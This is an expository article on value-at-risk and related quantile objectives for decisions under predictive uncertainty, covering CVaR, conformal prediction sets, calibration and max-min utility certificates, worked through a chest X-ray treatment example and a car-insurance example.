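# Value-at-risk objectives in sequential decision making under predictive uncertainty

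## What does it mean to maximise value-at-risk?

Value-at-risk (VaR) summarises an uncertain result with one number, the level the result reaches with a stated probability, such as 95%. It comes from finance, where it expresses how much a portfolio might lose. As Acerbi and Tasche noted in *Expected Shortfall* (2001), essentially all banks and regulators came to treat it as best practice.

VaR can also serve as a goal. In textbook decision theory, people choose the action with the best average result. A decision maker who maximises VaR instead chooses the action with the highest level that its result is nearly certain to reach. This is more complicated in practice because the probabilities usually come from a predictive model that may be wrong, and because decisions tend to come in sequences, where each one changes the situation for the next. The definitions are easiest to understand for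 a single decision with known probabilities.

### A single decision

A doctor sees a chest X-ray and must choose a treatment before learning the diagnosis. More generally, a decision maker sees an observation X, chooses an action a, and then learns the outcome Y. A utility u(a, Y) scores how good the action was given the outcome, and higher is better.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, used AI assistance to draw up a utility table for this case that represents clinical priorities. Their method works with any utilities. The version below adds a column of made-up probabilities for one patient whose X-ray looks mostly normal.

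| Diagnosis | Probability | No Action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0.02 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung Opacity | 0.03 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The expected utility of No Action is 0.90 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.03 × 1 = 9.03. For Additional Testing it is 3.60 + 0.14 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 4.44, for Quarantine 2.48, and for Antibiotics 2.27. A doctor who maximises expected utility therefore sends the patient home, since No Action scores about twice as high as the next best action.

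For VaR the doctor must first fix a risk level α, the permitted probability of falling short. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, then defines the VaR of an action, for a given observation, as

VaR_α(a) = the largest ν such that Pr[u(a, Y) ≥ ν] ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the outcomes that remain possible once the decision maker has seen X. To find it, start with a high bar ν and lower it until the action clears the bar with probability at least 1 − α.

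With α = 0.05, an action's VaR is the highest utility it reaches with probability at least 0.95. No Action gives a utility of at least 10 only if the patient is healthy, which has probability 0.90. It gives at least 1 if the patient is healthy or has Lung Opacity, but the probability of that is only 0.93. Its VaR is therefore 0, the utility it gives for pneumonia and COVID-19, which together have probability 0.07. Additional Testing gives at least 4 under every diagnosis and exactly 4 if the patient is healthy, so its VaR is 4. Antibiotics and Quarantine both have a VaR of 2. A doctor who maximises VaR therefore orders more tests and gives up slightly more than half of the expected utility, which makes sense only if a bad result matters much more than a good average.

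Kiyani and colleagues call a number like this 4 a utility certificate. It is a lower bound on utility, given before the outcome is known, that holds with probability at least 1 − α. Maximising VaR means choosing the action with the highest certificate.

### Two conventions for a quantile

If the doctor accepts a 10% chance of falling short (α = 0.10), the VaR of No Action rises from 0 to 10, because it yields at least 10 with probability exactly 0.90, the minimum required. The VaR of Additional Testing stays at 4, so the preferred action changes to No Action.

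The flip depends on a detail of definition. VaR is a quantile of the utility, and for discrete outcomes there are two common ways to define a quantile. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, distinguish them as follows, for a random result U:

- the upper α-quantile is the smallest z such that Pr[U ≤ z] > α;
- the lower α-quantile is the smallest z such that Pr[U ≤ z] ≥ α.

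Simeone's "largest ν" is the upper quantile, which *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) also uses. Kiyani and colleagues give the lower quantile in a footnote. For No Action, Pr[U ≤ z] is 0.07 for z from 0 to just below 1, and exactly 0.10 for z from 1 to just below 10. At α = 0.10, the lower quantile is 1, where that flat stretch begins, and the upper quantile is 10, where it ends. A doctor who uses the lower quantile compares 1 for No Action with 4 for tests, and still orders tests.

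Acerbi and Tasche show that the conventions differ only when the distribution has such a flat stretch at height exactly α. This never happens when utilities vary continuously over an interval, because they leave no gaps. It happens easily in tables with a handful of outcomes and round probabilities. The upper quantile is better suited to a guarantee. No Action yields 10 with probability 0.90, so a certificate of 1 would be valid but needlessly weak. Kiyani and colleagues also write their problem as finding the largest ν that meets the probability constraint, which gives 10, so their footnote and their optimisation problem disagree in these cases. From here on, VaR means the upper quantile.

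Choosing a convention does not stop small changes in the forecast from changing the decision. If a tenth of a percentage point of probability moves from Normal to Lung Opacity, No Action yields 10 with probability 0.899, and its VaR at α = 0.10 falls to 1 under either convention. This reverses the decision, although a doctor would hardly notice the change in the forecast.

### Averages over the worst cases

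VaR marks where the worst A% of cases begin, and does not depend on how much worse they get. Acerbi and Tasche note in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR gives the minimum loss in those cases, and they consider it more natural to ask what loss to expect in them.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) answers that second question. It is the average utility over the worst α fraction of cases. Authors also call it expected shortfall or average value-at-risk, and Acerbi and Tasche prove that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity up to the sign. One way to write it is as an average of quantiles:

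CVaR_α = (1/α) × the integral of the u-quantile of the utility, for u from 0 to α.

When outcomes are discrete, the worst α fraction may include only part of an outcome's probability, and the average then counts only that part. For No Action at α = 0.15, the worst 15% consists of 7% at utility 0, 3% at utility 1, and the remaining 5% drawn from the healthy patients, at utility 10. The average is (0 + 0.03 + 0.50) / 0.15, or about 3.5.

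At α = 0.10 the worst tenth is 7% at 0 and 3% at 1, so CVaR is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3. Both quantile conventions lead to this same 0.3, as Acerbi and Tasche show in general. CVaR also changes continuously with α, so it has no counterpart to the jump from 1 to 10. Here is how the four actions compare:

| Action | Expected utility | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 | VaR, α = 0.10 | Lower quantile, α = 0.10 | CVaR, α = 0.10 |
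|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 9.03 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Antibiotics | 2.27 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2.48 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Additional Testing | 4.44 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A doctor who maximises CVaR orders tests when α is below about 0.16, while one who maximises VaR does so only when α is below 0.10. They differ because VaR gives no weight to the sick patients once their total probability is no more than α, which is the case at α = 0.10.

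Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is more cautious than VaR and CVaR. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced it as the tightest bound on both that follows from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds tail probabilities using the average of an exponential of the result. For utilities it is a lower bound, so EVaR never exceeds CVaR, and CVaR never exceeds VaR. For No Action at α = 0.10, EVaR, CVaR and VaR are roughly 0.22, 0.3 and 10.

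### The opposite sign in finance

These definitions use the opposite sign from finance, which usually reports losses, so that a high number is bad. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology* describes VaR as a measure of the "worst expected loss" on a portfolio over a given period at a given confidence level. ("Expected" is loose wording, since VaR involves no average.) A portfolio that loses no more than €1 million with probability 95% has a VaR of plus one million in a bank's report. In terms of utility, its VaR is minus one million, because the result is at least −€1 million with probability 95%. A bank that wants a small VaR therefore has the same preference as the doctor who wants a large one.

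Setting the loss L = −U translates these definitions from utilities to losses. The largest guaranteed utility, with its sign reversed, becomes the smallest loss bound that holds with probability 1 − α, and the average of the worst utilities becomes the average of the largest losses. The Basel text defines expected shortfall as the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR. This works for market prices that move almost continuously, but it fails for the X-ray table. At α = 0.05 the VaR of No Action is 0 and no diagnosis gives a utility below 0, so there are no losses to average. Defining expected shortfall as the average over the worst α fraction of outcomes avoids this problem.

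Loss notation is common outside finance too. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) restates the problem of Kiyani and colleagues as minimising the average of a loss certificate, a bound that the loss does not exceed with probability at least 1 − α. The meaning of α also varies. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, use it for the confidence level, so their α = 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

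### Prediction sets and coverage

So far we have assumed that the doctor knows the probability of each diagnosis. In practice, a doctor has at best a model's estimate. To express uncertainty, a model can output a prediction set C(X), which is a set of outcomes that should contain the true one, instead of a single prediction. If the probabilities in the table are correct, the set {Normal, COVID-19} contains this patient's diagnosis with probability 0.95. The doctor can then use the max-min rule, which selects the action whose worst utility over the set is highest.

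Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true outcome. Conditional coverage requires Pr[Y ∈ C(x) | X = x] ≥ 1 − α for every x. Marginal coverage is weaker because it requires only Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α, on average over all cases. If 90% of patients have clear X-rays and the sets cover 97% of them, the sets can reach 95% coverage overall while covering only 77% of the remaining patients.

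### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that gives any predictor's sets a chosen marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that it needs no assumption about the model or about the shape of the data's distribution. The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, lay out in four steps:

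1. Split the labelled data in two, and fit the model on one part.
2. For each of the n cases in the other part, the calibration data, compute a score that is high when the true outcome surprises the model. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.
3. Sort the n scores and take as threshold the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new case, put into the set every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

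Suppose a hospital has 39 calibration X-rays and wants 95% coverage. Then k = 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the second-largest score, say 0.96. With the model's probabilities from the table, the new patient's four possible diagnoses have scores of 0.10 (Normal), 0.98 (Pneumonia), 0.95 (COVID-19) and 0.97 (Lung Opacity). The set contains the diagnoses with scores at or below 0.96, so it is {Normal, COVID-19}.

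*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof of coverage. The proof ranks the 39 calibration scores together with the score that the new patient's true diagnosis would get. If all orderings of the 40 cases are equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. The set misses the true diagnosis only when the new score is above the threshold, in one of the top two places, so it contains the diagnosis with probability 38/40 = 0.95. The third step uses n + 1 because the ranking includes the new case.

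The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. A bad model produces high scores on the calibration data, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets, so the coverage still holds but the sets are less useful. Too little calibration data has a similar effect. With 18 X-rays, k would be 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the method has to return all four diagnoses.

The proof uses exchangeability, the condition about the order of the cases. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines a collection of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn one by one from a hat without replacement, even though those draws are not independent. If the hospital installs a new scanner after collecting its calibration data, exchangeability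 probably fails.

The resulting 95% coverage is marginal because it averages over both patients and the calibration data that the hospital happened to collect. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a paper on planning radiotherapy, adds that the coverage is at least the requested level and almost exactly equal to it. When no two scores tie, the excess is less than 1/(n + 1), or 2.5 percentage points with 39 calibration cases.

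### Many decisions in a row

Medical treatment usually involves several choices. A doctor may order a test today, start antibiotics tomorrow, and change course if the patient gets worse. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the finite form that Hau and colleagues use, an MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. Each transition also brings a numerical reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

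A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the decision maker has observed. The most general policies can use the entire history of states and actions, and can choose at random. The return is the sum of the rewards over the sequence. Because the transitions are random, the return is uncertain even for a fixed policy, so it has an average, a VaR and a CVaR like any other uncertain utility. Maximising VaR in an MDP means finding the policy whose return has the highest VaR. With a single step and a single starting state, this is the doctor's original problem, with the diagnosis as the next state.

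## When is a quantile a better goal than an average?

The doctor who orders tests gives up about half the expected utility in exchange for a near-certain 4. People make a similar trade when they buy insurance. *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) gives the example of a $10,000 car whose owner can go without insurance, pay $112 for a policy with a $2,000 deductible (the part of any damage the owner still pays), or pay $322 for one with a $100 deductible.

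| Choice | Result with no accident (92%) | With a minor accident (7.5%) | With a major accident (0.5%) | Average | VaR, α = 0.25 | VaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0 | −$2,500 | −$10,000 | −$237.50 | $0 | −$2,500 |
| High deductible | −$112 | −$2,112 | −$2,112 | −$272 | −$112 | −$2,112 |
| Low deductible | −$322 | −$422 | −$422 | −$330 | −$322 | −$422 |

An owner who maximises the average goes without insurance, because both policies cost more than they pay back on average. An owner who maximises VaR at α = 0.05 buys the low deductible. At α = 0.25 the VaR maximiser also goes without insurance, because the 8% chance of an accident is well below the 25% of worst outcomes that VaR ignores.

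### One car or a thousand

A company with 1,000 such cars can spread the cost of a crash over all of them, unlike a private owner with one car. If the accidents are independent, the company's cost per car without insurance will probably be close to $237.50 and has a 95% chance of staying below about $290. This 95% limit rises to about $300 with the high deductible and about $331 with the low deductible. The company should therefore go without insurance whether it maximises the average or the VaR of its total result.

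An average is a good guide when the same choice comes up often enough for the results to even out. The usual argument for quantiles is that an average is less useful to someone who chooses only once, or who must stay above some minimum to carry on. Kiyani and colleagues make this argument for medical decisions, where a wrong treatment can kill and maximising expected utility can leave a significant probability of a poor outcome.

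Supporters of expected utility reply that their theory never depended on repetition. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused, but offered to take 100 such bets, being "virtually sure to come out ahead". A VaR maximiser with α = 0.05 would make the same choices, because one bet has a VaR of −$100, which is worse than not betting, while 100 bets together have a VaR of +$2,600.

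Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence might bring them to, cannot accept the 100 bets. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, they would rather stop before the last one, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The colleague was also ignoring a possible loss of $10,000, which is very improbable but still counts in expected utility.

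Samuelson's argument shows that "it evens out" does not justify expected utility, but it does not show that everyone should maximise expected utility. Someone who fears large losses can build that fear into the utility function, and Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give an exponential function that makes the car owner prefer the high deductible to no insurance. But they note that such functions are hard to interpret and to elicit from people. Most owners would find it easier to say that they want to be 95% certain of losing no more than $500.

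### How much a good average guarantees

Someone who needs a floor might hope that a high enough average would provide one. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 10 and that the average is at least 9. Let p be the probability of a utility of 4 or less. Those cases add at most 4 each to the average and the others at most 10, so

9 ≤ 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p,

which gives p ≤ 1/6. No better bound is possible, because an action that yields 4 with probability 1/6 and 10 otherwise has an average of exactly 9. If it yields 3.99 instead of 4, it can still average 9 while falling below 4 in almost one case in six.

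The same steps work for any maximum utility M, any guaranteed average m, and any level t below m:

Pr[U ≤ t] ≤ (M − m) / (M − t).

This is Markov's inequality, applied to the gap between the utility and its maximum. Rearranged, it shows that an average of at least M − α(M − t) guarantees a VaR of at least t. For a VaR of 4 at α = 0.05, the average must be at least 9.7. An average below 9.5 does not guarantee a VaR above 0, since the utility could be 0 with a probability of slightly more than 5%. In the X-ray example, No Action has an average of 9.03 and a VaR of 0.

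A guaranteed quantile gives an equally weak guarantee on the average. If utilities cannot be negative, a VaR of v implies only that the average is at least (1 − α)v. For Additional Testing, this bound is 3.8, not much below the true average of 4.44. The choice of goal therefore matters most when the best possible result is far above the level the decision maker can secure.

### Safety first

In 1952, the British economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule, under which an investor names a disaster level and picks the portfolio least likely to fall below it. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, shows that whether such an investor likes positive skew (roughly, a small chance of very large gains) depends on the investment's term, its expected return and the disaster level.

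Roy's rule minimises the probability of falling below a fixed level, while a VaR maximiser fixes that probability at α and maximises the level. The two are closely related, since an action's VaR is at least d exactly when the probability of falling below d is at most α, but they can lead to different choices. If the doctor sets the disaster level at 5, Additional Testing falls short whenever the patient is healthy, which is 90% of the time, and No Action falls short only 10% of the time. A doctor following Roy's rule would therefore choose No Action, although one maximising VaR with α = 0.05 would order tests. Roy's rule suits people who know which result would ruin them, and VaR is better for those who know how often they can tolerate falling short.

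Low-income farmers often belong to the first group. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, argues that expected utility fits their decisions only under highly restrictive assumptions, and proposes "lexicographic safety first" instead, in which safety takes priority over other goals.

Banks took up VaR in the 1990s. J.P. Morgan published its method for calculating it in 1994, and in 1996 the Basel Committee decided to let banks use their own VaR models to work out how much capital to hold against market losses. However, Rostek (2010) notes in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that practitioners typically use VaR to rule options out, then maximise the average among those that remain. This differs from maximising VaR. If the car owner requires a VaR of at least −$2,200 at α = 0.05, only the two policies qualify, and the high-deductible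 policy has the better average. So the owner buys no insurance when maximising the average alone, the high-deductible policy when maximising the average subject to the VaR limit, and the low-deductible policy when maximising VaR.

### Preferences that need only a ranking

Economists have also studied what kind of person would maximise a quantile. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1988, showed that such a person needs only a ranking of outcomes. If m is a continuous, strictly increasing function, it changes the scores but keeps their order, and

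VaR_α(m(U)) = m(VaR_α(U)).

The action with the highest VaR before the change therefore still has the highest VaR after it.

Expected utility lacks this property. Suppose the doctor decides that needless tests are only a small nuisance, and changes every 4, 7 and 8 in the utility table to 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6. The order of the scores stays the same, but the expected utility of Additional Testing rises from 4.44 to about 9.25, overtaking No Action at 9.03. A doctor who maximises expected utility therefore switches to ordering tests, while one who maximises VaR at α = 0.05 orders them under both tables. This robustness is valuable when nobody can say whether a needless test should score 4 or 9. Rostek adds that some outcomes, such as careers or school grades, have a natural order but no natural distances between them, so any average of them depends on arbitrary numbers.

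In 2009 the economist Christopher Chambers proved a converse. As de Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, summarise it, a rule for valuing distributions must be a quantile if it meets three conditions:

- monotonicity: the value never falls when the distribution improves at every level;
- ordinal covariance: rescaling the outcomes with an increasing function rescales the value in the same way;
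- a technical continuity condition.

Later work has varied these conditions. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) proves that a form of ordinal covariance is enough by itself, and implies monotonicity, for a wider class of quantiles in which the weights on events need not add up like probabilities. In *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, Bellini and Peri (2021) start from a weaker condition called locality, which requires the value to stay the same when probability shifts only among outcomes above it or only among outcomes below it. They obtain generalised quantiles, in which the permitted probability of falling short of a level can depend on that level.

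Rostek derives both the quantile and the person's beliefs from axioms about choices between actions. Under the central axiom, every action has a "pivotal" event. The person cares about the outcome in that event, and only about whether the other outcomes are better or worse than that one. At α = 0.08, for example, the pivotal event for No Action is that the patient has Lung Opacity, so the VaR is 1, the action's utility in that case. Lowering the utility for healthy patients from 10 to 2 would not change the VaR. In a 2019 *Econometrica* paper, de Castro and Galvao use a simpler ordinality axiom for a finite set of states and extend the theory to decisions over time.

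These theorems make a strong case for quantiles when the scale of utility is arbitrary, but a weaker one when the scale has a meaning, as with money or years of life. A person who would accept a slightly worse floor for a much better typical result is relying on the sizes of differences in utility, which ordinal covariance discards. For the same reason, Rostek advises against maximising quantiles when the spread of outcomes matters.

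Since the shape of the utility function doesn't affect the choice, α alone describes a person's attitude to risk. In Rostek's model, a lower α means greater aversion to downside risk, and at α = 0 the person considers only the worst case. This makes it hard for people with different attitudes to compromise. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, considers a committee whose members use different quantiles. Suppose one member uses 5%, another uses 15%, and the committee settles on 10%. Two investments may have the same 5% and 15% quantiles but different 10% quantiles, and then the committee prefers one of them although neither member does. To avoid this with a single quantile, the committee has to adopt one member's level. An intermediate level is acceptable only under the weaker requirement that the committee respect the members' unanimous comparisons between an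 investment and a sure payoff.

Quantile maximisers are also indifferent too often, as Manski found. Suppose a new version of No Action gives 9 instead of 1 to patients with Lung Opacity. The new version is never worse and sometimes better, but its VaR at α = 0.05 is still 0. Manski proposes breaking ties with a second criterion.

### The independence objection

Expected utility rests on the independence axiom. It says that if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when some third prospect replaces both of them with the same probability. Quantile maximisers violate it. Take α = 0.05 and two gambles:

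- A gives a utility of 10 with probability 0.92, and 0 otherwise.
- B gives 4 for certain.

The VaR of A is 0 and that of B is 4, so a VaR maximiser prefers B. Suppose a fair coin is tossed first, and the person gets 10 on heads and the chosen gamble on tails. With A, the probability of getting 0 falls to 0.04, so the VaR is 10. With B, the person gets 4 half the time, so the VaR is still 4. The VaR maximiser now prefers A, although the coin toss affected both options equally.

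No expected-utility maximiser can make this pair of choices, whatever its utility function. The coin toss halves the difference in expected utility between A and B, which cannot change the sign of that difference. Roy's rule cannot produce this pair of choices either, because the probability of reaching a fixed level is itself an expected utility, with a score of 1 for reaching the level and 0 for missing it. The violation appears only when the probability is fixed and the level varies.

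Rostek describes a related difficulty in inferring beliefs from bets. Someone who maximises the median is indifferent between a bet that wins with probability 0.3 and one that wins with probability 0.2, because both will probably lose. If both bets also win on a separate event with probability 0.25, the chances of winning become 0.55 and 0.45, and the person prefers the first. Under the usual method, the initial indifference implies that the original two events are equally likely, so Rostek had to construct another method.

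Manski replies that rationality does not require independence. On his view, any behaviour is rational if it follows from a consistent ranking of probability distributions, and expected utility is one "tightly specified" model among several. Quantile maximisers have such a ranking because they give every option a single number. Samuelson shows that some other rules do not produce a consistent ranking. For example, a person who always picks the option that is more likely to leave them better off can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

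The preference for A after the coin toss also makes sense, because the coin cuts the risk of getting 0 from 8% to 4%, which is within the 5% that the person was willing to accept. This reply is convincing if the person chooses once and carries the choice through, but less so if the person can reconsider after the coin lands on tails, when the risk is back to 8%. The objection is therefore stronger when decisions come in sequence.

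### Calibrated forecasts and averages

Both goals require probabilities, which the decision maker usually gets from a model. A forecast is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive it, each outcome occurs at its forecast rate. If a model gives many patients the probabilities in the X-ray example, then 90% of those patients should be healthy, 2% should have pneumonia, and so on. Simeone calls this distribution calibration, because the whole list of probabilities must be right.

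Calibrated forecasts are exactly what an expected-utility maximiser needs. To "best-respond" to a forecast is to choose the action that would have the highest expected utility if the forecast were correct. Consider all the patients who receive a particular forecast q. Because the forecast is calibrated, the average utility of action a among them is

the sum over outcomes y of q(y) × u(a, y),

which is just the expected utility that the doctor calculates from q. The best response is therefore the best single action for this group. The same holds for every other forecast, so no other rule for turning forecasts into actions does better on average.

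The result compares only rules based solely on the forecast, and a calibrated forecast can be almost useless. Simeone gives the example of a model that ignores the observation and always reports the overall frequency of each outcome. If the X-ray probabilities were the hospital's overall rates, the model could report them for every patient and be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who maximised expected utility would then send everyone home.

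### Can calibration serve quantiles too?

Kiyani and colleagues present calibrated forecasts as the right tool for maximising expected utility, and prediction sets as the right tool for maximising VaR. Sets are a poor tool for averages. If the doctor knows only that {Normal, COVID-19} contains the diagnosis with probability 0.95, she can't tell which action is best on average, because No Action is best if the patient is probably healthy and Quarantine is best if the patient probably has COVID-19. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly object that a set doesn't show how plausible each of its members is, and that preparing for the worst of them may not suit the situation.

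Full distribution calibration also works for quantiles, so the other half of the pairing is less strict. Under this calibration, the utility of each action among patients who receive forecast q has the distribution that q implies. The quantiles computed from q are therefore as accurate as the average, and the doctor can maximise VaR by treating the forecast as correct.

Full calibration is hard to achieve with an informative model. With four diagnoses and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 286 possible forecasts, and with ten diagnoses there are 92,378. To check calibration directly, a hospital would need many patients for each forecast the model uses. Hullman and colleagues note that the probabilities from neural networks are often uncalibrated. Some methods correct a model for many overlapping groups of cases at once, but they need impractical amounts of data even when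 the number of labels is only moderately large.

Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a less demanding goal. It requires forecasts to be right only on average among the cases in which they lead to the same action. This is enough for the doctor to predict the average utility of each action correctly, and to know that always replacing one action with another would not help.

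It is not enough for VaR, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that every patient either is healthy or has COVID-19, with the utilities from the table:

| Share of patients | Forecast probability of COVID-19 | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% |

A doctor who maximises expected utility chooses No Action for both groups. Over all patients, the average forecast and the actual frequency are both 9.2%, so the forecasts are calibrated for this doctor's decisions, and the predicted average utility of 9.08 is correct. A doctor who maximises VaR at α = 0.05 tests the second group, with a certificate of 4 that always holds. This doctor chooses No Action for the first group, with a certificate of 10, because its forecast risk is only 4%. The certificate of 10 fails for 10% of the first group, or 8% of all patients, which is more than the permitted 5%.

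The certificates fail because the hospital checked the forecasts only in the groups that matter to an expected-utility maximiser. If it also checked them among the patients to whom the second doctor promises a utility of 10, it would find the error and could correct it. The hospital could therefore tailor calibration to quantiles, but it would have to know in advance which promises the doctor would make. With a prediction set, only the probability that the set contains the outcome has to be right, and conformal prediction can ensure this on average over cases without requiring the doctor's utilities.

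## How does a prediction set bound value-at-risk?

Coverage is about outcomes and VaR is about utilities, and the max-min rule links the two. Suppose the doctor has a set C that contains the patient's diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. Call the action that the rule selects a*, and its worst utility over the set m. Simeone proves that m is a valid certificate for a*:

1. If the diagnosis is in C, then u(a*, Y) ≥ m, because m is the lowest utility that a* gives for any member of C.
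2. The utility therefore reaches m at least as often as the set contains the diagnosis, so Pr[u(a*, Y) ≥ m] ≥ Pr[Y ∈ C] ≥ 1 − α.
3. The VaR of a* is the largest level that a* reaches with probability at least 1 − α. Since m is one such level, VaR_α(a*) ≥ m.

In the X-ray example, the set {Normal, COVID-19} has probability 0.95. The utilities over this set are:

| Action | Normal | COVID-19 | Worst in the set |
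|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Additional Testing | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The max-min rule picks Additional Testing, with a certificate of 4 at α = 0.05. The doctor found the same action and number earlier by computing VaR from the probabilities, but now she only needs to know that the set has 95% coverage.

The second step is an inequality because an action can reach its certified utility even when the set excludes the true diagnosis. Additional Testing yields 7 for pneumonia and 10 for Lung Opacity, so in this example its utility never falls below the certified 4. Kiyani and colleagues write the two probabilities as equal in their proof, but this slip is harmless because they need only the inequality.

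A certificate can also be lower than the VaR it bounds. Suppose a second patient's X-ray points to COVID-19, so that the probabilities of Normal and COVID-19 are swapped, to 0.05 and 0.90 respectively. The set {Normal, COVID-19} still has probability 0.95, and the max-min rule still gives Additional Testing a certificate of 4. But Additional Testing yields at least 7 unless the patient is healthy, which now has a probability of only 0.05, so its VaR at α = 0.05 is 7.

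The proof applies to any action, not only the max-min action a*. Whenever the set contains the diagnosis, every action yields at least its worst utility over the set. The four numbers in the last column of the table are therefore all valid certificates, and they hold simultaneously with probability at least 0.95. The max-min rule picks the action with the highest certificate. A doctor who chooses another action still has that action's certificate, and a colleague with a different utility table can compute valid certificates from the same set.

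### Value-at-risk as the best worst case

For a fixed action a, the lemma shows that no set with enough coverage can have a worst utility above the action's VaR. Simeone also shows that one of these sets reaches it, so that

The value-at-risk of an action a, VaR_α(a), is the maximum, over all sets C with Pr[Y ∈ C] ≥ 1 − α, of the minimum of u(a, y) over y in C. Any prediction set that contains the outcome Y with probability at least 1 − α therefore gives a lower bound on VaR_α(a), which is the minimum utility of a over the outcomes in that set.

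The set C₀ = {y : u(a, y) ≥ VaR_α(a)} reaches the maximum. It contains every outcome for which the action does at least as well as its VaR. By the definition of VaR, such outcomes have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so C₀ has enough coverage. Even the worst outcome in C₀ gives a utility of at least VaR_α(a).

No Action at α = 0.05 illustrates the identity. The three illnesses have a total probability of 0.10, so a set with probability at least 0.95 must contain Normal and either COVID-19 or both pneumonia and Lung Opacity. No Action yields 0 for COVID-19 and for pneumonia, so its worst utility is 0 over every such set, and its VaR is therefore 0. The set {Normal, Lung Opacity} would raise the worst utility to 1, but its probability is only 0.93.

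At α = 0.10, the set {Normal} is large enough to be valid. The worst utility of No Action over this set is 10, which equals its VaR. The larger set {Normal, COVID-19} is also valid at α = 0.10, but a doctor given this set will order tests, with a certificate of only 4.

The identity depends on defining VaR as the upper quantile. Under the lower quantile, the VaR of No Action at α = 0.10 would be 1, even though {Normal} gives a valid certificate of 10. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) also switches to the upper quantile when it derives the best sets.

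So far the action was fixed. To maximise VaR, the doctor searches for the best action, using the identity to find the best set for each one. The order of these two searches doesn't matter, so she can instead start with the sets, find the max-min action for each, and keep the set with the highest certificate. That set's max-min action maximises VaR. Simeone concludes that a VaR maximiser loses nothing by working from the right set instead of the full probabilities.

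For the second patient, the right set at α = 0.05 is {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}. It has probability 0.95, and Additional Testing yields at least 7 for each of its members. This set has more members than {Normal, COVID-19} and leaves out the second most likely diagnosis, but its certificate is 7 instead of 4. Finding such sets from data is a separate problem.

### Certificates on average over patients

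The identity uses the probabilities for one particular patient, which nobody knows. Conformal prediction offers coverage on average over patients, so Kiyani and colleagues state the doctor's problem in the same terms. The doctor chooses a policy a(x), which assigns an action to each X-ray, and a certificate ν(x), which may also differ from one X-ray to the next. The problem is to

maximise E[ν(X)] subject to Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

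The doctor wants the highest average certificate for which at least 95% of the certificates (for α = 0.05) turn out to be true. If the certificate ν had to be the same for everyone, the best ν would be the VaR of the utility over the whole population. Since the certificate can vary, the best average is at least as high as this VaR.

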